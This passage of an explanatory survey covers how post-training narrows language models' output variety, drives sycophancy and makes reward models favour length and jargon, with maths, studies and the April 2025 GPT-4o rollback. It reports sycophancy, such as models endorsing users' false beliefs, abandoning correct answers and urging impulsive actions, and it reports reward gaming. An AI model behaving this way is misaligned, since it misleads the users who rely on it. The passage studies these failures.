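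The RL-Zero versions kept 93% of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning need not remove much of it, but these versions also changed less in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, and a judge model rated their stories no higher than the base model's. The loss of variety also depended on the reward. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. On the school mathematics problems, where only one answer earns the reward, Instruct's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's variety, far more than its average of 5%.

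### What became less varied

On a set of creative writing prompts, Think's score for lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only distinct words and phrases would therefore have suggested that variety had improved. By another measure that Karouzos and colleagues used, 16 stories from the base model had the variety of about seven entirely different ones, while 16 from the finished models had the variety of fewer than three.

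Some of the loss of variety is desirable. Suppose a base model answers a question 16 times. It gets nine answers right, all by the same method, and makes seven different mistakes. A trained model that uses this method correctly all 16 times gives less varied responses, but it has lost only errors. To separate the loss of errors from the loss of variety among correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety first among all responses and then among only the correct ones. The table shows how much of the loss remained in the second measurement.

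| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

A common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The narrowing among correct answers makes this less useful. On the school mathematics problems, the method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, since Think was already right 93% of the time and its responses were nearly all alike. On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, it made every model less accurate.

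Stories have no correct answer, so this method cannot break down their loss of variety. The judge model preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Part of the base model's variety may well have been bad writing, which few users would miss. But removing bad writing does not explain why the better stories resemble one another.

### Answering without reasoning

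The Think model always reasons before it answers, and this might make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section into the prompt, so that the model went straight to its answer. The weights stayed the same, so the test isolated the effect of changing the prompt.

Omitting the reasoning lowered accuracy by 18 points on the school mathematics problems and by 32 on geometry, but made the answers hardly more varied. The largest reported gain in variety was in stories, where the score rose by 0.046, about a seventh of the roughly 0.34 lost from the base model. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety is in the weights. Work on character names by Mozo Quesada and colleagues supports this. They compared four models with reasoning switched on and off, and found names slightly more repetitive with it on.

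The paper's abstract goes further, stating that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". One unsuccessful prompt change can't establish that, and Zhang and colleagues report another that worked much better.

### Asking for several answers at once

In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for a set of answers with probabilities, as in the first section's example of US states. In the extreme case, training has narrowed a model so completely that a request for one joke always returns the same joke. A request for five also returns the same list every time, but that list contains five jokes. A program can then draw from the list in proportion to the probabilities the model gave, and the result may come close to the base model's distribution.

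When Tülu 3 wrote poems, verbalized sampling kthe diversity score at about 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% for direct requests and 45.4% for the base model. Zhang and colleagues report that it retained 66.8% of the base model's variety, against 23.8% for direct requests. These figures cover only one model and one task. In another example, three direct responses to the opening "Without a goodbye" were all about a woman called Elara who had left a man called Liam. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a disc jockey who collapsed at his turntables.

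The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both found that training had changed the weights so that the model gave a narrower range of answers to an ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues showed that the weights still contained many alternatives, which a different request could bring out, but a user who asks for one story still gets the usual one. Even with the better prompt, the model's poems lacked a third of the base model's variety. Springer and colleagues also found that asking for several stories at once increased variety without closing the gap to the base model. Some of the lost variety can therefore be recovered at inference, but recovering the rest seems to require a change in training.

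The probabilities may not be necessary. When a model writes five responses in one go, it reads the earlier ones before writing the next, so it can avoid repeating itself. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for different numbers of answers, and found that asking for all of them in a single prompt gave the most varied set. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and these ratings can be used to compare a plain list with a list that includes probabilities.

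| Task | One answer per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced over 90% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, where nearly all of it came from asking for probabilities. These ratings come from ten topics per task, so the contrast may not hold generally, but they do not support treating the probabilities as unnecessary.

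Raising the temperature is a cruder remedy. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain why it works poorly, with evidence from 14 models. In part of their study, they had a model complete the text after each of its candidates for the next token, and a judge model marked which completions made sense. A few sensible tokens had most of the probability, and the other sensible ones were far down the list, mixed with tokens that led to nonsense. A higher temperature makes low-ranked tokens of both kinds more likely.

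Discarding unlikely tokens avoids nonsense but also removes sensible alternatives, and the losses multiply as the text gets longer. If each of 20 choices keeps 90% of the sensible continuations, only about 12% of the sensible texts remain possible. In one example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

### What happens when a name is forbidden

Character names are easy to count, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues used them to compare several remedies. They collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Their measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the number of all named characters, it is

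sum over names of c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Without any remedy, the average was 7.3%. In French, Leo accounted for 16.6% of the models' characters but 0.7% of births in the national register, so the names were not simply popular ones.

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Giving each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names to avoid brought the figure down to about 1.6%, but the models then began to repeat other names. Google's Gemma 3 used "Hemlock" 44 times, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid stock phrases repeated "Fitzwilliam". The models also invented more names. In English, the share of characters whose name appears in an American register of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

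Mozo Quesada and colleagues stress this displacement, although the ban still removed more than three quarters of the repetition. The displacement suggests that the tendency isn't tied to a few fixed words. Without Elara, the model's probabilities for the remaining names are still very uneven, so another name replaces it. Rare names in the post-training data might explain why OLMo used Elara in particular, but removing them from the data could make a different name common without increasing variety.

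A version of verbalized sampling was more effective. The model wrote each story with placeholders for the characters' names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program chose one set. This alone reduced repetition by 89%. The reduction reached 95% when the program also counted the names it had used and rejected frequent ones. This count provided a record of earlier stories, which the model lacks because it starts each story afresh. Part of the additional reduction was guaranteed, because the program directly limited the repetition being measured.

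### Models that are too varied

The studies so far use the base model as the standard for variety. For some purposes a better standard is how much people vary. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

C(π) = sum over answers of π(y|x)²

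They divide the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, a higher ratio means it is too uniform, and a lower one means it is too varied. In the earlier example with three stories, C is 0.38 for the original probabilities and 0.64 for the sharpened ones, giving a ratio of 1.7.

They tested four small models that had already been through post-training. On questions from large social surveys, three of the four were too uniform, with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they compared program structure and allowed for partial similarity, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it, and more data moved them closer still.

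Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two values of C is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. So if a model predicts human answers almost perfectly, its answers must be almost exactly as varied as people's. After only a little training, a model will still be too varied if it started with its probability spread over answers that people seldom give, and too uniform if it started with too much probability on the most popular answers.

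Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data reduced variety, which is consistent with this result because fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its examples. Their examples were less varied than the base model's output, while the other study's examples came from thousands of different people. Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's output when a few similar models have written the examples, but it has no built-in tendency to do so.

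In preference optimisation, by contrast, the target can be narrower than the starting distribution. When γ is 3, the most likely of the three stories has a probability of 0.78 at the optimum. More comparisons from the same raters would give a more accurate estimate of their preference and bring the trained model closer to 0.78.

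## Agreement with the user's mistaken beliefs

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a false belief that the user states or implies in the prompt, for instance by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. Agreement with a true belief doesn't count, since agreeing is usually part of a good answer when the user is right.

Researchers test for sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion, because a single answer can't show why the model agreed. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. A model that answers yes may be agreeing with the user, or it may have learned this common misconception from its training text. The opinion changed the answer if the model answers no without it, whereas another yes points to the misconception.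 Because sampling also makes answers vary, researchers compare how often the model is wrong with and without the opinion over many questions.

### Paired prompts

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, factual questions first neutrally and then with a tentative guess from the user. A wrong guess reduced accuracy most in Llama 2, by up to 27%, and least in GPT-4. In another test, the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The user had suggested no other answer, so the model cannot simply have been repeating words from the prompt.

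Later tests use a stricter standard for whether a model knows the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. This rules out most lucky guesses, including those caused by a preference for one position.

Changing its answer may also be reasonable if the model was unsure. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 55% and a wrong one 45%, and users who name one of the two are right 60% of the time. If a user names the wrong answer, Bayes' rule raises its probability to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.22), or 55%, so a sensible listener would switch. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty.

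*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) separates initially correct answers from uncertain ones. With reasoning switched on, Qwen changed 56.1% of its uncertain answers, and Doubao 39.8%, to wrong answers that matched the user's false belief. Both rates were higher than without reasoning.

### What raters reward

To test whether raters favour agreement, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression using these labels correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing.

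Other things being equal, raters preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the best predictors of their preferences. They also preferred truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but if raters preferred agreement 56% of the time, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds that the model agrees by 11.

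In a second experiment, the user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The researchers sampled thousands of responses that agreed with it and kept the ones that a reward model scored highest. The reward model for Claude 2 scored these persuasive responses above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above them, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, so some may have chosen the sycophantic response because they believed its false argument, not because it agreed with the user.

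Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons, taking into account whether the user was right. In all three, raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on models' answers) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

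Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. For false claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters therefore don't always reward sycophancy, and the result depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge. Even so, a reward model trained on many valid claims could learn to score agreement highly in general.

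### When a reward increases agreement

The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, which the first section stated without proof, takes only a few lines to derive for agreement. Let g(y) be 1 if a response y endorses the user's belief and 0 if it does not, and write w(y) for exp(r(x,y)/β). The optimum multiplies each response's probability by w(y)/Z, where Z is the average of w over the reference model's responses. The new rate of agreement is therefore

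average of g·w / Z

The old rate is the average of g. Subtracting it, and using the fact that Z is the average of w, gives

change = (average of g·w − average of g · average of w) / Z = Cov(g, w) / Z

Agreement grows exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing responses have a higher average w than the rest. For a yes-or-no behaviour like this one, the formula becomes simpler. Let p₁ be the share of the reference model's responses that agree and p₀ the share that do not. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average of w in each group. Then the average of g·w is p₁m₁, and Z is p₁m₁ + p₀m₀, so

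change = p₁ p₀ (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose 30% of a model's responses agree with a false belief, agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting the user earns 0.5, and β is 1. Then m₁ = e ≈ 2.72, m₀ = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and Z ≈ 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1.65 ≈ 1.97. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.07/1.97 ≈ 0.11, so agreement rises from 30% to about 41%. Agreement rises to 54% if β is 0.5 and to 98% if β is 0.1.

A model that almost always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes, changes much less because p₁p₀ is close to zero. If only 0.1% of its responses agree with the user, the same rewards with β = 1 raise the rate to 0.16%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but this depends on β, and with β = 0.1 the rate would reach 13%. Avoiding amplification also requires the model to be confident when the prompt contains the user's opinion. A model that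 always answers the neutral question correctly may still agree with 30% of users who suggest a wrong answer, and training can then amplify that agreement.

A second example shows how average rewards can mislead when β is small. Suppose that every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and 10% earn 3. The average reward is then 1 for agreement and 0.3 for corrections. With β at 2, agreement rises from 30% to 34%, as expected from the averages. With β at 0.5, it falls from 30% to 7%, because the few corrections that earn 3 make up most of m₀.

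### How raters' choices become a reward gap

A reward model learns from raters' comparisons of two responses. A comparison can teach it to favor agreement over correction, or the reverse, only if one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Most comparisons aren't like this, so they reveal little about agreement.

Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in a mixed pair. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the difference between the two rewards is then ln(P/(1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging this difference over mixed pairs:

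B = average of ln(P/(1 − P))

If the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, B is the difference between the average reward for agreeing and the average reward for correcting. The gap of 0.5 in the example would result if raters preferred agreement 62% of the time in every mixed pair.

The average reward can be slightly higher for correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but B, the average reward for agreement minus that for correction, is −0.09, because the very low reward of the one bad response outweighs the small advantage of the other nine.

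Real reward models do not reproduce every choice. If their probabilities are off by ε on average, and all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). For example, if δ is 0.1 and the bias B is 0.5, the gap must be positive when the average error is 3 percentage points, but not necessarily when it is 5.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own questions, and their large preference for agreement with false moral claims is consistent with this conjecture. However, the three datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters, so the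 conjecture still needs a direct test.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give higher scores to agreement, using prompts from the tests by Sharma and colleagues. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and to correct the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the average score was higher for agreement. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

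The next test was whether these gaps predict what happens when a system selects responses by reward. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. Let U(y) be the probability that a random response scores no higher than y. The other N − 1 responses all score no higher with probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of y by N · U(y)^(N−1). The resulting formula resembles the one for training:

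change = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Suppose 30% of a model's responses agree with a user's mistaken belief, the rest correct it, and every response that agrees scores higher than every correction. The highest-scoring of eight sampled responses will then agree with the user 94% of the time, because it is a correction only when all eight are.

The researchers applied best-of-N to a different model from the ones that had produced the 128 responses. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This is good evidence that the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of the change.

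The figure of 30–40% is less certain. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, which reward models may score more highly regardless of content. In one prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer, so rewarding agreement would be appropriate. The reward models were also much smaller than those companies often use. The theory assumes that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons.

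### Two proposed remedies

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a given prompt is

λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the worked example, λ is 0.5. Agreement and correction then both earn 0.5, and the rate of agreement stays at 30%. Among distributions that keep agreement from rising, the resulting one has the smallest KL divergence from the result of ordinary training, so it should preserve most of what the model learned from the reward.

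A developer would need a program that recognises false beliefs and distinguishes endorsements from neutral replies. Training might favour replies that the program misjudges, such as endorsements it does not recognise. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty also does not change the original 30%.

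One proposed way to avoid inheriting raters' biases is to judge responses with explicit rules or other models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that such judges can introduce the same problem. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony included rewarding responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

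The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on rewards from a judge with these instructions, and other copies on rewards from a judge instructed to favour the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages and the second with 36.9%. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. With 20 random values, the direction varied.

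### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides agreeing with factual errors, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to the second, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the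 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while users' feedback scores agreement 1 higher than correction. With weights of 80% and 20%, correction's combined score is 0.2 higher. With weights of 60% and 40%, agreement's is 0.1 higher. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal model agrees 5% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second.

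OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the trial probably had the same bias as the new reward signal. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

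By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions it adds to every conversation, and it says this mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began replacing the model's weights with those of the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish experiments testing each change separately. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible cause, but its share of the effect is unknown. Research supports the idea that users favour agreement. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants preferred the sycophantic models, although a single conversation with one reduced their willingness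 to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28%.

### Agreement before preference optimisation

The theorem describes how training changes a model's rate of agreement, but the rate may already be high. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. The table shows the percentage of responses they counted as sycophantic for two of those models.

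| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Repeating the user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validating users who ask for advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

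Across the three models and three tests, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

This is convincing for the advice test, where nearly all of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning. It is less convincing for opinions, because the base models already scored above 70%, and choosing at random between two options would score about 50%. In Tülu 3, opinion agreement rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of DPO, and 7.2 of those points came during DPO. In OLMo 3, more than half of the rise came during the last stage, reinforcement learning after DPO.

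Only the first test concerns answers known to be wrong, and the base models scored highest on it. Their scores are hard to compare with the others because base models do not reliably hold a conversation, but these results do not support the idea that preference optimisation created this kind of agreement.

The findings are compatible with the theorem, which allows a reward to either reduce or increase agreement. If public reward models favour agreement on only a minority of prompts, preference optimisation should often lower average agreement. Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on the effects of earlier rewards. If preference optimisation had made the models that wrote OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples agreeable, OLMo could have learned this tendency by imitation.

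### Measurements on models of 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement with a false, disputed or unverifiable claim. A judge model assessed whether the tested model had agreed inappropriately in each response, and in a check of 299 responses it matched the majority human judgment 92% of the time. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so sycophancy is no longer shared by all leading models on this test. The rates do not estimate how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use, because the users were invented and the messages were designed to be difficult.

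The researchers then added a paragraph describing the user, as a chatbot with memory might. This raised the rate in every model, by 7.0 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. Describing a different person had little effect, so the models seem to have responded to the match between the description and the message. The description added only 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated it from the message.

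Each model's weights stayed the same, so the prompt caused these increases. Their sizes differ because some models are much more sensitive to the prompt than others. The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any description of the user, the average rate of agreement was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for the most open ones. Raters in the preference datasets also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to correction, so models may have learned part of this difference from them.

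## Long answers and other surface features that reward models favour

Post-training often makes a model's answers longer. One cause is that raters slightly prefer longer answers, and a reward model can turn this into a strong preference, much as it can with agreement with the user. But answers also get longer when no rater is involved and a program gives every correct solution the same reward, whatever its length. Part of that increase may come from the way the training algorithm averages over tokens.

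### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three public comparison datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both chat replies in each pair, one of them from a prompt designed to produce a worse reply.

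| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain remained.

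Among the preference datasets that Singhal and colleagues compared, the longer answer won least often in WebGPT, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had the highest correlation with length. In most comparisons, this reward model gave nearly equal scores to both answers. Where the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, even if the raters had chosen the shorter one. A slight imbalance in the data can therefore become a strong preference for length if length is the easiest feature for the reward model to learn.

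They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A panel of language models, standing in for human raters, preferred answers from the model trained for length to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the real reward models gave win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%. Another test suggests that the panel was not merely rewarding length. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training for length did, but they won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length must therefore also have changed what the answers contained. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model reached the target length by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, the win rates for training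 for length fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

Balancing the comparisons, so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, had mixed results. On Stack, it cut the average answer length to 148 tokens, and the panel preferred these answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model matched the raters' choices only 52.6% of the time.

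### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model that scores long answers highly may be responding to something that comes with length, such as completeness. To separate the two, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) altered one feature of an answer at a time. It tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

GPT-4o first answered a question and then rewrote its answer to add the feature. For length, it was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, because comparing a rewrite with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the feature with the effect of being rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

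Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons, preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. When the answers differed in vagueness, the models chose the vaguer one in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose flattery slightly less often than people did, but chat models acting as judges chose it far more often.

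The rewriting did not keep the content exactly the same. In the paper's example of a longer answer about exercise, GPT-4o added advice to jog or cycle for 30 minutes a day. The results for lists may have a more basic problem, because the paper prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing lists. If the experiment also used that instruction, the two versions may have differed in flattery rather than in lists.

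The Skywork data explains some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The preference for length is harder to explain this way, because the correlation between length and raters' choices was about the same in this sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter text.

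To correct the reward models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these comparisons per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people |
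|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The correction clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. For length, it made the reward models choose the longer version less often, but there is no good evidence that their choices matched people's more often. If people prefer the longer version in three pairs out of ten, a reward model that chooses the longer version in three of the other pairs matches their overall rate but disagrees with them on six pairs. For lists and flattery, the reward models had started at or below the human rate, so the correction moved them away from that rate.

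### How GRPO divides by length

In 2025, DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1-Zero gave steadily longer answers during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), could have caused part of the increase.

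Like the version of RLHF described in the first section, GRPO compares each rollout with a group of rollouts for the same question. It gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four rollouts are right and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in a rollout according to that rollout's advantage. But GRPO first divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so an advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 per token in one of 1,000.

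Training therefore pushes down each token of the short wrong answer ten times as hard as each token of the long one, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. Neither effect comes from the reward, which is the same for every wrong answer and the same for every right one. Under the objective in the first section, responses with equal rewards would keep their relative probabilities.

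Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm common in RLHF, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

Their fix, called Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics, once with each algorithm. At first, answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Once the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five sets of test problems, wrong answers were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

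This is good evidence that the algorithm's averaging can lengthen answers without any reward for length. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once. It also doesn't explain the early growth, so some of the extra length may well have been useful reasoning.

The effect appears to vary. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it "not very significant" in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. Advantages in a group do sum to zero, but wrong answers could still get longer while right ones get shorter. In a small measurement reported in *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left right answers at 212.

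In that study, wrong answers were already a third longer than right ones before training, probably because hard problems take more work and cause more errors. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports longer wrong answers in a model trained with GRPO, but without a comparison with the starting model, such a gap is weak evidence that the algorithm is at fault. The paper also describes DAPO, an alternative that gives every token in a group equal weight by dividing by the group's total number of tokens.

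### Reward models tested in 2026

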